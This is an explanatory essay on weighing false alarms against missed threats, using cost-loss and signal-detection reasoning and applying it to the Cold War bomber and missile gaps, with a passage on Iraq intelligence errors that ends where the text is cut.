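# The costs of overestimating and underestimating catastrophic threats

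## False alarms, misses and the rule for weighing them

Threat assessment means estimating how likely a harmful event is, or how large a danger has grown, so that someone can decide what to do about it. Governments assess foreign arsenals, terrorist plots and epidemics, weather services assess storms, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies assess their own models. An estimate can be a probability ("a 10% chance of attack") or a quantity ("200 missiles"). A false alarm is an estimate or warning that puts the threat higher than it turns out to be, and a miss is a real threat that the assessors rated too low or never warned of.

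False alarms and misses both draw blame. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, by the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers, describes how critics attacked the American agencies for failing to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 and, in the same decade, for wrongly concluding that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. But blame is a poor guide to how much harm an error does. Comparing the harms requires a loss function, which is a rule that assigns a loss to each possible error according to its kind and size. A fire brigade loses an hour when it drives out to a piece of burnt toast, but a house may burn down if it ignores a real fire. Anyone who treats these two errors as equally bad is also using a loss function, but one that is poorly suited to fires.

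### The cost-loss rule

The simplest case is a choice of whether to act against a threat that will either strike or not. Let C be the cost of protective action and L the loss if the threat strikes and nobody has acted. Assume for now that acting prevents the entire loss.

| | The threat is real | There is no threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | Correct warning: costs C | False alarm: costs C |
| **Do not act** | Miss: costs L | Correct silence: costs nothing |

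Suppose the threat has probability p. Acting costs C whatever happens. Doing nothing costs L if the threat is real and zero otherwise, which averages out at pL. So acting is cheaper when C is less than pL, or

p > C/L.

The fraction C/L is the cost-loss ratio, and here it is also the warning threshold, the probability above which a warning or an action is worthwhile. Meteorologists have used this model since the 1960s. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) gives an everyday example: people who trust a forecast of a 10% chance of rain should take precautions only if their own cost-loss ratio is below 10%.

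Most protective action does not work completely. If it prevents only a share e of the loss, then acting costs C plus the part that gets through anyway, (1 − e)pL. Setting that against pL gives

p > C/(eL).

Suppose an action costs 1 and is meant to prevent a loss of 100. If it works completely, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above 1%. If it prevents a quarter of the damage, the threshold rises to 4%. If it prevents less than 1%, the threshold exceeds 100%, so the action isn't justified even when the threat is certain. People tend to forget effectiveness (e) in an emergency, when the danger seems large enough to justify any measure. Effectiveness also depends on timing. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) counts an alert that arrives too late for the planned response as a missed one, which amounts to setting e to zero.

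Researchers in some fields write the rule in terms of the two errors. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) covers security operations centres, where analysts sort through automatic alerts about possible attacks on computer networks. It sets the cost of a missed attack at 10 and of a false alarm at 1, which gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 10), or 9.1%. The threshold is not 10% because each error's cost is measured relative to the right choice. A false alarm wastes C, while a miss wastes only L − C, because the defenders would have had to spend C to avoid the loss. With C = 1 and L = 11, C/L also gives 9.1%.

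The decision now depends on how C and L are set. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) acknowledges that its threshold for closing a bridge changes with the values engineers put on rebuilding, lives and disrupted traffic, and that its result holds only for the assumed costs. Since a collapse usually costs far more than a traffic jam, the method triggers warnings while the risk is still fairly low.

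The rule works as stated only if the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues show how to correct for poor calibration. If the event follows only 3% of the "10%" forecasts, the user should compare 3% with the cost-loss ratio instead of 10%. This correction requires a long record of past forecasts, which exists for rain but not for nuclear war.

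There is often more than one forecaster. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares formulas for combining two probabilities and finds that the right one depends on how the sources relate to each other. A plain average suits cases where one source has the right model but nobody knows which, and a geometric average of the odds suits cases where both repeat the same evidence. The choice can change the decision. Suppose one expert gives a threat a 2% probability, another gives it 20%, and the threshold for acting is 10%. The plain average is 11%, which is above the threshold, but the geometric average of the odds gives a probability of just under 7%.

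### The boy who was right to cry wolf

Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* applies the rule to Aesop's fable, in which a shepherd boy twice calls the villagers out to a wolf that isn't there and gets no help when one finally comes. The paper assumes that a response takes six villagers an hour at $10 each, so C = $60, and that a wolf's visit costs three sheep worth $200 each, so L = $600. The ratio C/L is 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%.

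A boy who follows this advice will give many false warnings. If the probability of a wolf were just over 10% each time he warned, nearly nine in ten warnings would be false, which is how Roulston and Smith get their false-alarm rate of "possibly as high as 90%". The villagers in the fable stopped responding when the rate was around 67%.

Ninety percent is the upper limit on the share of warnings that are false. The actual share is lower because on some days the boy sees grey fur and is nearly sure there is a wolf. How much lower depends on how often he gets such strong evidence. If he were equally likely to arrive at any probability between 0 and 1, the average probability behind his warnings would be 55%, so 45% of them would be false. For rare events, Roulston and Smith use a distribution in which higher probabilities are exponentially rarer. With one of the steeper settings they plot,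 the average probability behind a warning is about 20%, so about 80% of the warnings are false.

Now count the money for a hundred such warnings. The villagers run out a hundred times, at a cost of $6,000, of which $4,800 goes on the eighty occasions with no wolf. Had they stayed at home, twenty wolves would have cost them $12,000. The village is $6,000 better off with a boy who is wrong four times out of five. (This assumes that they keep coming when he calls; if false alarms put them off, the best threshold can be a good deal higher.)

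A sound rule will produce a high share of false warnings when precautions are a small burden, the potential loss is large and strong evidence is scarce. A high share is therefore not in itself evidence that anyone has done a bad job.

### When the loss is enormous

Catastrophic threats push the ratio toward zero, and the rule's advice begins to look strange. Blum and Paté-Cornell built a warning model for an intelligence analyst and applied it to the days before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in Oahu, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. The analyst in the model starts on 27 November and hears no radio traffic from the Japanese carrier fleet. Every twelve hours she revises the probabilities of six possible targets, then either issues an alert or waits for another signal.

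Oahu is never the most likely target in the model, which gives it a probability of 9.5% before accounting for the radio silence, against 85.5% for Manila Bay. But Blum and Paté-Cornell treat an unwarned strike on Oahu as 100,000 times as bad as an alert. With that weighting, the best time to warn of an attack on Oahu is 2 December, when the probability of an attack within the next week is too small to show on their chart. Even on 6 December, it is only 2.5%.

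I would be slow to conclude from this that the Navy got its sums wrong.

They acknowledge that the costs rest on their own sense of history, that there is very little evidence of what the commanders of 1941 would have said, and that the result depends heavily on those inputs. The model also assumes that the crisis will come sooner or later, so an alert can be premature but never truly false. This builds a low cost for false alarms into the model. In reality, a fleet that put to sea whenever the risk of attack reached one in 100,000 would seldom be in port, its training would suffer, and C would soon rise above 0.00001. The exercise does show that the most likely attack may not be the one most worth a warning.

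The rule stops being useful when the loss, L, is infinite. Tetlock and Mellers observe that few politicians want to admit to any tolerance for underestimating a radiological attack on an American city, and that this position, read literally, requires infinite tolerance for false alarms. An infinite L makes C/L zero, so every threat with any probability at all calls for action. But a government with a limited budget has to choose among several possible catastrophes, and the rule can't rank them if every loss is infinite.

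### Threats that come as quantities

Many estimates are of an amount, such as how many missiles the other side has. A defence ministry has to build its own forces around a single estimate of that number. Let u be the loss for each missile by which the estimate is too low, and o the loss for each missile by which it is too high.

Start with a low planning figure and consider raising it by one. If the true number is higher, the extra unit saves u. If the true number is lower, it wastes o. Raising the figure pays as long as u times the probability that the truth lies above it exceeds o times the probability that the truth lies below it. The two sides balance where the probability of the truth lying below the figure equals

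u/(u + o).

The best figure is the u/(u + o) quantile of the forecast distribution. With u = 4 and o = 1, it is the 80th percentile, which the estimators think has an 80% chance of being at or above the true value. It is the median only when the two costs are equal.

Suppose the estimators believe that every number from 0 to 500 is equally likely. Planning for the median, 250, has an average cost of 312.5 in these units, while planning for the 80th percentile, 400, has an average cost of 200. The higher figure will be too high four times in five, just as most of the shepherd boy's warnings are false.

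This is the cost-loss rule again. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues treat the choice of a level of protection as a series of yes-or-no decisions, one for each additional unit. An unneeded unit costs C and a missing one costs a net L − C, so o = C and u = L − C. The best level is therefore the quantile at (L − C)/L, which is one minus the cost-loss ratio.

The result depends on costs that rise in a straight line. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018), a study of call centres, notes that if costs rise with the square of the error, the best forecast is a different quantity called an expectile, which

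 takes in how far off the extreme values lie as well as how likely they are. With the same four-to-one weights, the missile figure drops from 400 to about 333. The loss function in *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* has separate settings for how lopsided the costs are and how steeply they climb, and a defence planner would have to settle both.

The planning figure of 400 already includes a judgement about how harmful each error would be, so it is not a best guess at how many missiles exist. If the ministry passes it along as the estimate, the next official may add another safety margin and count the caution twice. This is a good practical reason for Tetlock and Mellers's proposal that intelligence agencies report probabilities and leave elected leaders to weigh the errors.

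### Discrimination and the warning threshold

The discussion so far has treated the quality of the evidence as fixed. Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar in the Second World War, provides a way to measure it. In the theory, each case has a score for how threatening it looks. Real threats score higher on average than harmless cases, but the two groups overlap, and a score in the overlap could belong to either. An assessor has to choose a threshold score above which to sound the alarm. Discrimination is the ability to tell real threats from harmless cases, wherever that threshold is set, and it depends on how far apart the two groups lie. It is usually measured by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the groups' averages in units of their spread.

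Tetlock and Mellers compare two equally skilled forecasters who try to tell unstable authoritarian regimes from stable ones. Forecaster A hates false alarms, so he sets a high threshold for predicting collapse and misses many collapses. Forecaster B hates misses, so he sets a low threshold and predicts many collapses that never happen. Moving the threshold would turn either forecaster into the other without making him more skilled, so an agency that shifts its threshold after each scandal only swaps one kind of error for the other. Only better discrimination between stable and unstable regimes would give both forecasters more hits and fewer false alarms while letting each keep his priorities.

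The overlap causes more errors than one might expect. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, by Scurich, John and Burns, calculates the error rates for picking low-risk airline passengers for quicker screening. If both errors are equally serious and both groups are equally common, each error rate is about 31% at a d′ of 1, 16% at 2 and 7% at 3. At a d′ of 1, an airport that allows no more than 10% of the riskier passengers into quicker screening must send about 60% of the harmless ones through slower screening. If it allows only 1%, it must send 90%. The paper lists published d′ values of about 0.8 for eyewitness identification of faces, 1.0 for tornado forecasts and 1.5 for forecasts of rain in Chicago. Values of 3 or more are rare.

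The rarer a threat is, the stronger the evidence must be to justify an alarm. Scurich and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold. In the terms used here, it is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, multiplied by the odds against the threat. An alarm is justified when the evidence is at least that many times more likely under a real threat than under a harmless case. The formula follows from the cost-loss rule and Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

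If wolves come to the shepherd boy's village on 10 days in 1,000, the odds against a wolf on any given day are 99 to one. A false alarm wastes $60 and a miss wastes $540, a ratio of one to nine, so the village should respond only to evidence that is at least 11 times as likely on a wolf day as on a quiet one. Suppose the boy shouts on nine of the ten wolf days and on 10% of the 990 quiet days. His d′ is about 2.6, far better than that of the rain forecasts, but his shout is only nine times as likely on a wolf day, which is below the threshold of 11. The village pays $7,080 in all, for 108 responses at $60 each and one unanswered wolf at $600. Ignoring him altogether would have cost $6,000.

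With the same eyesight and a stricter threshold, the boy would catch about six of the ten wolves and raise about 13 false alarms. The total cost would fall to roughly $3,400, so the village would be better off even though he would miss more wolves. He would need better eyesight to reduce both misses and false alarms at once.

The example also shows why the phrase "false alarm rate" is confusing. Tetlock and Mellers use it for the share of harmless cases that set off a warning, which is 10% for the boy before he raises his threshold. Roulston and Smith use it for the share of warnings that are false, which is 92% for the boy at that same threshold.

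How much discrimination can improve depends on the threat. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) describes an impossibly good system that knows an earthquake's final size and position the moment it starts. Even this system produces both false alarms and misses, because the shaking at any one spot typically varies by a factor of two around the best prediction. In 10 million simulated earthquakes, it sent an alert whenever very strong shaking was more likely than not. Excluding cases where it correctly sent no alert, 63% of the outcomes were missed alerts and only 25% were correct alerts. When discrimination can't be improved further, only the alert threshold can be adjusted, and people who could tolerate many false alerts did best with warnings at much lower levels of expected shaking.

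### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

People can identify a false alarm or a miss only in hindsight, so neither label shows whether the decision was good. If villagers run out at a 20% chance of a wolf and find none, they have raised a false alarm but made a good decision. Running out at a 2% chance would be a bad decision even if they happened to meet a wolf. Whether the choice was good depends on what probability the evidence supported that day, what the villagers would have to give up to act, and how much of the loss they could have prevented.

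People are bad at weighing false alarms against misses. Tetlock and Mellers cite research on outcome bias, the habit of judging decisions by how they turned out, and hindsight bias, the habit of exaggerating how far one saw an event coming. Successful warnings are also hard to judge, because when a warning leads to action that stops an attack, the record can look exactly like that of a false alarm.

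The claim that an assessment "was right on the evidence" can be used to excuse almost any single mistake. Tetlock and Mellers accept that when an event given a 90% probability doesn't happen, that alone doesn't show the assessment was wrong; a single case can disprove only forecasts of 0% or 100%. They propose making analysts give numerical probabilities for many well-defined questions over a long period, then checking whether the things they called 80% likely happened 80% of the time and whether they gave higher probabilities to what happened than to what didn't. An agency that writes "quite possible" can't be tested this way, because readers may take the phrase to mean anything from a 10% to a 70% chance.

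Catastrophes are too rare to provide a track record for an assessor, so the assessor's score has to come mostly from smaller, more frequent events. We can only guess whether skill at assessing those carries over to once-in-a-century events, but this is still a better way to judge an assessor than by the most recent disaster.

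## The bomber gap and the missile gap

Between 1955 and 1961, American intelligence agencies twice forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range nuclear weapons than it went on to build. These false alarms became known as the bomber gap and the missile gap. Both forecasts were numerical, so we can compare them with later counts. The cost of the errors is harder to estimate because the United States had several other reasons to build bombers and missiles.

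### Twenty-eight aircraft over Moscow

In July 1955, air force officers from the American embassy in Moscow watched 28 Bisons, a new type of heavy bomber, fly past at an air show. Air Force intelligence officers assumed that the Soviets owned about twice as many as they had shown and raised their estimates of the production rate. In 1956 the American intelligence agencies predicted in their joint forecast, the National Intelligence Estimate, that within four or five years the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. The Soviets had built only 93 Bisons when they closed the production line in 1963.

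*Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of where the figure of 500 came from. Air Force analysts had worked out the floor space of the Bison factory from German wartime photographs. They assumed that the factory ran two shifts, its workers would speed up at a standard rate, it made aircraft in batches of ten, and the Soviets would soon open a second factory. They also believed that the Soviets wanted to destroy a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers. According to Kaplan, analysts accepted whatever seemed to confirm that belief, even when other evidence pointed elsewhere.

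Economists at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), led by Edward Proctor, checked the batch size by reading tail numbers in photographs taken near the factory. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The batches therefore held five aircraft, and production was about half of what the Air Force thought. Air Force officers replied that the sample was too small to outweigh everything else they knew. (Analysts later suspected that some of the 28 aircraft had circled round and flown past twice, though Kaplan notes that nobody has confirmed it.)

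They were still arguing when the Soviets tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October. The agencies then dropped their high bomber forecasts, and by 1960 photographs from the U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, had confirmed that the bomber fleet was small. But hardly anyone stopped believing that the Soviets were building a force to destroy those targets. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence simply changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number 500.

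### Five hundred missiles

On 7 November 1957, a panel that the government had asked to study fallout shelters delivered a much broader report. *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), usually called the Gaither report after the panel's first chairman, warned that by 1959 a Soviet missile attack might find the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American nuclear bomber force, "almost completely vulnerable". It recommended raising military spending by half. President Eisenhower kept the report secret and ignored most of it, but journalists soon learned its conclusions.

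Five days later, the agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 if they rushed. Some SAC intelligence officers expected as many as 1,000. The United States planned to have 65 Atlas missiles ready by 1961. The agencies had seen the Soviets test a missile, but they had no solid evidence of how many the Soviets were making.

Lin, in *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace* (2012), explains why analysts in this position tend to guess high. Many feel obliged to show policymakers the worst possible harm, and when they consider only what an adversary could do, they leave out the mistakes and delays that any real programme suffers. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also encouraged high guesses by boasting that his factories were mass-producing ICBMs.

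Doubts about the forecast began with the small number of Soviet test flights. By the summer of 1958, CIA scientists tracking Soviet launches had counted only six ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, the company that made the Atlas, thought this was impossible. His own engineers needed at least twenty tests before a missile was ready for use, so he reasoned that a country about to deploy a hundred must have made far more than six. He concluded that the CIA was missing tests, and he and Senator Stuart Symington complained to its director, Allen Dulles. An investigation found no missing tests. Lanphier was right that a country about to deploy a hundred missiles would have made more than six tests, so the low count was evidence against the forecast.

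It took the agencies a long time to accept this. In August 1959 a panel of outside scientists and officers noted that the Soviets had made 25 tests, not the 30 to 40 it had expected, and concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace. The agencies adopted this view in their next forecast, approved in February 1960. They also began to count missiles on launchers, since a missile in a warehouse can't be fired at short notice. And they began to forecast what the Soviets probably intended to build instead of the most they could build. In January 1960 Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, chaired a bad-tempered hearing and demanded to know why Dulles had changed "the yardstick".

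By then the analysts were trying to prove that the Soviets did not have a large missile force. Proctor and his deputy, Roland Inlow, worked out from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and they found no trace of such an effort. In April 1960 a joint working group reported on about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the Soviet test range. Air Force officers answered that the missiles must be in places the U-2 had not photographed. Some SAC officers gave briefings on missiles hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries, a theory that photographs of empty fields could not disprove.

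U-2 flights might have settled the question, but Eisenhower had stopped them for sixteen months to avoid provoking the Soviets. On 1 May 1960, the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two of the suspected sites. Three months later, the intelligence agencies issued a forecast with 36 dissenting footnotes. The CIA expected the Soviets to have 400 ICBMs in mid-1963, while the Air Force expected 700 and the Army and Navy expected 200.

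### What the satellites found

In August 1960 the first successful CORONA satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. US intelligence agencies still estimated 50 to 100 launchers in June 1961, but satellite photographs from that June and July showed them what a real launch complex looked like. Their estimate of 21 September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the figure to between 10 and 25. The Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50.

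The table compares forecasts from 1960 and 1961 with the launcher counts that CIA analysts later established. The September 1961 figures come from the State Department, and the rest come from Bird and Bird.

| Soviet ICBM launchers | All agencies, February 1960 | Air Force, February 1960 | Army and Navy, 1960 | All agencies, September 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mid-1960** | 35 | 35 | a few | – | 4 |
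| **Mid-1961** | 140–200 | 185 | 50 | 10–25 (September) | 4 |
| **Mid-1962** | 250–350 | 385 | 125 | – | 38 |
| **Mid-1963** | 350–450 | 640 | 200 | 75–125 | 91 |

The agencies' February 1960 forecast of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high, and even the Army and Navy's was more than 12 times too high. The errors shrank later because the Soviets eventually deployed missiles. By mid-1963, the Army and Navy were off by a factor of about two and the Air Force by a factor of seven.

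Daniel Ellsberg, who advised the government on nuclear planning, gave the best-known version of the comparison as four Soviet missiles against about forty American ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* uses the episode to cast doubt on claims of an "AI gap" with China. It repeats Ellsberg's statement that the agencies estimated exactly four in 1961, but the September estimate was 10 to 25. The count of four came later, so the agencies' estimate was still somewhat high even with satellites.

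In about 1958 the Soviet leaders seem to have decided to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs and wait for a smaller model, and this was the main thing American analysts had missed. The first model was reliable but enormous, and crews couldn't leave its supercooled fuel in the missile for long. The Soviets kept testing it, partly because the same rocket launched spacecraft, and the analysts reasonably took the continued testing as a sign that deployment was coming.

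Satellite photographs not only lowered the estimate but also reduced both false alarms and misses. They showed that many suspected areas held no ICBMs. They also revealed sites that nobody had suspected, at Yoshkar-Ola and Kostroma, which were two of the five confirmed or possible launch complexes in the September estimate. The agencies kept their estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe, almost unchanged and became more confident in it. Discrimination improved even though the estimators thought they had good intelligence on only a little more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be.

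### What the false alarms cost

The United States built more than 2,000 B-47 bombers and almost 750 of the longer-range B-52s. After the Soviet test and Sputnik, it started or sped up about a dozen programmes for nuclear attack. The Soviets began the 1960s with four launchers, and during that decade the United States expanded its main force of land-based missiles, the Minuteman, to 1,000. Large forces also keep costing money after they are built, and in the mid-1960s defence planners estimated that replacing older Minutemen with newer models would cost $2.9 billion over five years.

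These totals include weapons the country would have wanted anyway. The cost of the error is only the difference between what it built and what it would have built with accurate forecasts, which budgets don't show. But two people in a good position to judge believed the difference was substantial.

The first was Lyndon Johnson, who had chaired the hearing about the yardstick in 1960 and was president by 1967. That year he told a gathering, asking not to be quoted, that satellite photographs had shown American guesses to be "way off". "We were building things that we didn't need to build," he said, in Lin's version. He thought the photographs alone were worth ten times the $35 to $40 billion the country had spent on space. His estimate was rough, but the spending he mentioned covered the whole space programme, and spy satellites were only part of it. The photographs could therefore have been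 a bargain even if they were worth a small fraction of what he claimed.

The second was Robert McNamara, secretary of defence from 1961. In June 1967, according to the National Security Archive (2021), he called the arms race an "insane road" for both countries. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech that September (1967), he acknowledged that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans, but he didn't say the decision to build it had been wrong. The Soviets had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many, and he argued that a planner had to prepare for the worst plausible case.

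In the same speech, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), McNamara warns of a danger beyond the expense, an "action-reaction phenomenon" in which the Soviets would respond to a heavy American missile defence by building more missiles to overwhelm it. Unnecessary American missiles could have a similar effect, but it is hard to show that the missile gap changed Soviet plans in this way. In September 1961 the American agencies believed that Soviet leaders already wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable, and the Soviets were by then testing two new models. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists blames the American rush for leaving presidents only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The rush may have brought this about sooner, but the Soviets had tested an ICBM before the missile gap began, so it would probably have happened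 a few years later anyway.

The gravest consequence may have been the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but the link is disputed. One explanation is that Khrushchev saw missiles in Cuba as a cheap way to make up for the shortage of long-range missiles shown in the table. He had hundreds of shorter-range missiles that couldn't reach the United States and very few that could. His bluff had also failed, as Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, made clear when he told the Soviet ambassador that the gap favoured the United States. Another explanation is that Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba after the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. A third is that Kennedy's talk of a missile gap convinced Soviet leaders that he was inventing an excuse to strike first, but the evidence for this is thin.

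Even if the first explanation is right, the false alarm was at most partly to blame. Bird and Bird date the American lead to 1961 at the latest and probably to 1959, so Khrushchev would have been behind even without any extra missiles from the Kennedy years. Accurate intelligence exposed his bluff. The overestimates could have made his position worse by speeding up the American programme, but how much worse depends on how much they sped it up.

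### Would the buildup have happened anyway?

There is good evidence that the estimates had influence. *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976), the Joint Committee on Defense Production's reprint of the Gaither report, ranks the report among the documents that most shaped American strategic thinking. The high estimates also reached strategists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, who had no way to check them. They stopped receiving the joint forecasts after 1958 and saw mainly the Air Force's figures. When they tested their conclusions against a smaller threat, they used 150 or 250 Soviet missiles because they didn't know that the Army and Navy expected 50.

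The estimates influenced thinking, but that doesn't show they changed how many weapons the country bought. Eisenhower, who was president when the estimates were highest, resisted them. He had an aide find out what had become of the bomber gap, learned how many of its assumptions had failed, and was suspicious of the missile gap. The missiles he did approve were a response to real events. After the Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit, the United States would have sped up its own rocket programs whatever number of Soviet missiles the CIA predicted for 1962.

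The Air Force had its own reasons for wanting high estimates of Soviet forces, which helped it argue for a large American force and a bigger share of the defence budget. Hardened shelters were an obvious way to protect SAC's bombers on the ground from Soviet missiles. Kaplan reports that the Air Force resisted shelters, which might have cost $10 billion, and supported spreading the bombers over more bases and keeping some in the air. Those measures would wear out the aircraft and justify buying more of them. The Air Force therefore seems to have used the estimate mainly to support what it already wanted, rather than to decide how to respond to the threat.

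Elections mattered too. Symington was preparing to run for president in 1960, and he and other Democrats heard only the Air Force's numbers. John F. Kennedy used the phrase "missile gap" in August 1958 and kept attacking the administration over it after officials briefed him in July 1960. Historians still disagree about how much he knew. Eisenhower could have answered more fully by describing the U-2 photographs, the best evidence against the false alarm, but he wanted to keep the flights secret.

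The timing of the missile buildup is the strongest evidence against blaming the estimates for it. In February 1961, within weeks of taking office, McNamara told reporters that if there was a gap, it favoured the United States. By September the agencies had withdrawn their high figures. The country still built its 1,000 Minutemen, most of them after officials knew that the missile gap didn't exist. McNamara justified this by saying that the Soviets might still catch up. The Air Force had wanted several thousand ICBMs, so 1,000 may have been partly a compromise between McNamara and his generals.

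I think the estimates made the buildup earlier, easier to defend politically and probably somewhat larger, but that competition for budgets and the weapons already in development account for most of it. If the agencies had forecast four launchers in 1957, the United States would still have built Atlas, Minuteman and a fleet of missile submarines. It might have built fewer of them, and a president could have taken longer to decide how many he needed.

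### Was it a reasonable hedge?

McNamara's defence was that a planner who can't see the other side's forces should prepare for more than he expects. The quantile result supports this, because the best planning figure is above the median forecast when being one unit short does more harm than having one too many. The result can be applied to the 1960 forecasts given in the *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The Army and Navy had expected 50 Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200.

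Suppose a planner thought each forecast equally likely to be right, and counted each surplus missile as one unit of loss and each missing missile as four. The average loss would be 333 units from planning for 50 missiles, 100 from planning for 150, and 67 from planning for 200. The planner should therefore choose 200, the Air Force's figure, even without thinking it more likely to be right than the others. This holds as long as a missing missile is more than twice as bad as a surplus one. Given what a successful surprise attack would have meant, many people at the time would have put the ratio far higher than two.

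The calculation justifies what the planner did, but it does much less to justify the estimates. The true number was four, well below all three forecasts of 50, 150 and 200. The range of forecasts was too narrow and too high, which is a failure of calibration. The estimators would have helped the planner more by admitting that the number could be anything from a handful to several hundred.

The Air Force also presented 200 as its best judgement of what the Soviets would have, not as a hedge, and officials who took it at face value could then add a margin of their own. How much more harm a shortfall does than a surplus depends on what a surplus missile does. If it only wastes money, four to one may be too low. If it also pushes the Soviets to build another, the surplus does more harm, and once that harm exceeds half the harm of a shortfall, the CIA's figure becomes the better choice.

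The case for hedging was also much stronger in 1957 than in 1960. A high planning figure made sense in November 1957, when the Soviets had just tested a missile that no one could defend against and American agencies could see almost nothing of what went on at Soviet factories. By the spring of 1960, analysts knew that testing was slow, and they had checked 95 suspected sites without confirming a single launcher outside the test range. Each finding was weak evidence alone, since the Soviets might have hidden their missiles well, but together they should have moved the forecasts further than they did. The Air Force kept raising its forecast for mid-1963, from 640 in February to 700 in August.

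One forecast, from the Army and Navy, would have changed the decision. Kaplan points out that the CIA and the Air Force disagreed over very little, since most SAC bases would be in danger by mid-1961 on the Air Force's numbers and by the end of that year on the CIA's. On the Army and Navy's numbers, SAC would face no great danger until mid-1963, by which time the United States would have missiles in submarines and underground silos. Few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took this forecast seriously. They knew that the Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for money and would gain from a small Soviet threat, and they remembered that the head of Naval Intelligence had for years refused to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb. These were fair reasons for suspicion, but they applied just as well to the Air Force, and officials would have done better to ask all the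 services for their evidence.

### Wohlstetter's charge

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, had done much to spread the fear that Soviet missiles could destroy SAC on the ground. His 1974 article "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?" argued that the CIA had systematically underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would deploy.

He was largely right about the 1960s. American officials in the middle of the decade didn't expect the Soviets to try to match the American force, yet by 1970 the Soviets had more ICBM launchers than the United States. This may be partly because analysts who had been embarrassed by the missile gap overcorrected and became too slow to predict growth. Satellite photographs of silos under construction also couldn't show whether the Soviets would decide to dig more in five years' time. The estimators of September 1961 had recognised this problem and declined to give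 any number beyond mid-1963.

His charge of a steady bias toward underestimation holds up less well for the 1970s, when the agencies erred in both directions. An official review in 1979 found that they had predicted roughly when Soviet missiles with several warheads would enter service, but had underestimated how fast the missiles would gain accuracy and warheads and overestimated some other improvements.

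Wohlstetter's article nevertheless helped persuade the government to let a group of outside critics, known as Team B, examine the secret evidence in 1976. Its members shared his view that the agencies were too complacent. They forecast that the Soviets might have 500 of a new bomber, the Backfire, by early 1984, more than twice the 235 the Soviets actually had. Richard Pipes, the historian who led the group, maintained that its real subject was Soviet strategy and that it had correctly said Soviet planners meant to win a nuclear war if one came. Other scholars accept that Soviet military doctrine was offensive but say that Pipes confused plans for fighting a war with a wish to start one.

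## The missed attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq

The United States made three large errors about Iraq and al-Qaeda between 1990 and 2002. Its intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991. Ten years later, the government failed to stop al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's Islamist network, from flying airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. In October 2002 the agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. American troops invaded five months later and found almost none of what the agencies had described. Each missed threat made the next warning easier to believe, so it is hard to attribute the harm done by the Iraq war to any single mistake.

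### Iraq's hidden nuclear programme

In November 1990, with Iraqi troops occupying Kuwait, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They thought so because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*. President George W. Bush set up the commission in 2004 to find out why the agencies had been wrong about Iraq before the 2003 invasion. After the Gulf War, the agencies learned that Iraq had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had thought. It had been trying several ways to enrich uranium, the step that makes it usable in a bomb, and had built four centrifuges for the purpose.

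This miss did little direct harm, largely by luck. Bombers wrecked most of the key nuclear sites during a war fought over Kuwait, and Iraq never restarted the programme. The lesson analysts drew from the miss caused harm later.

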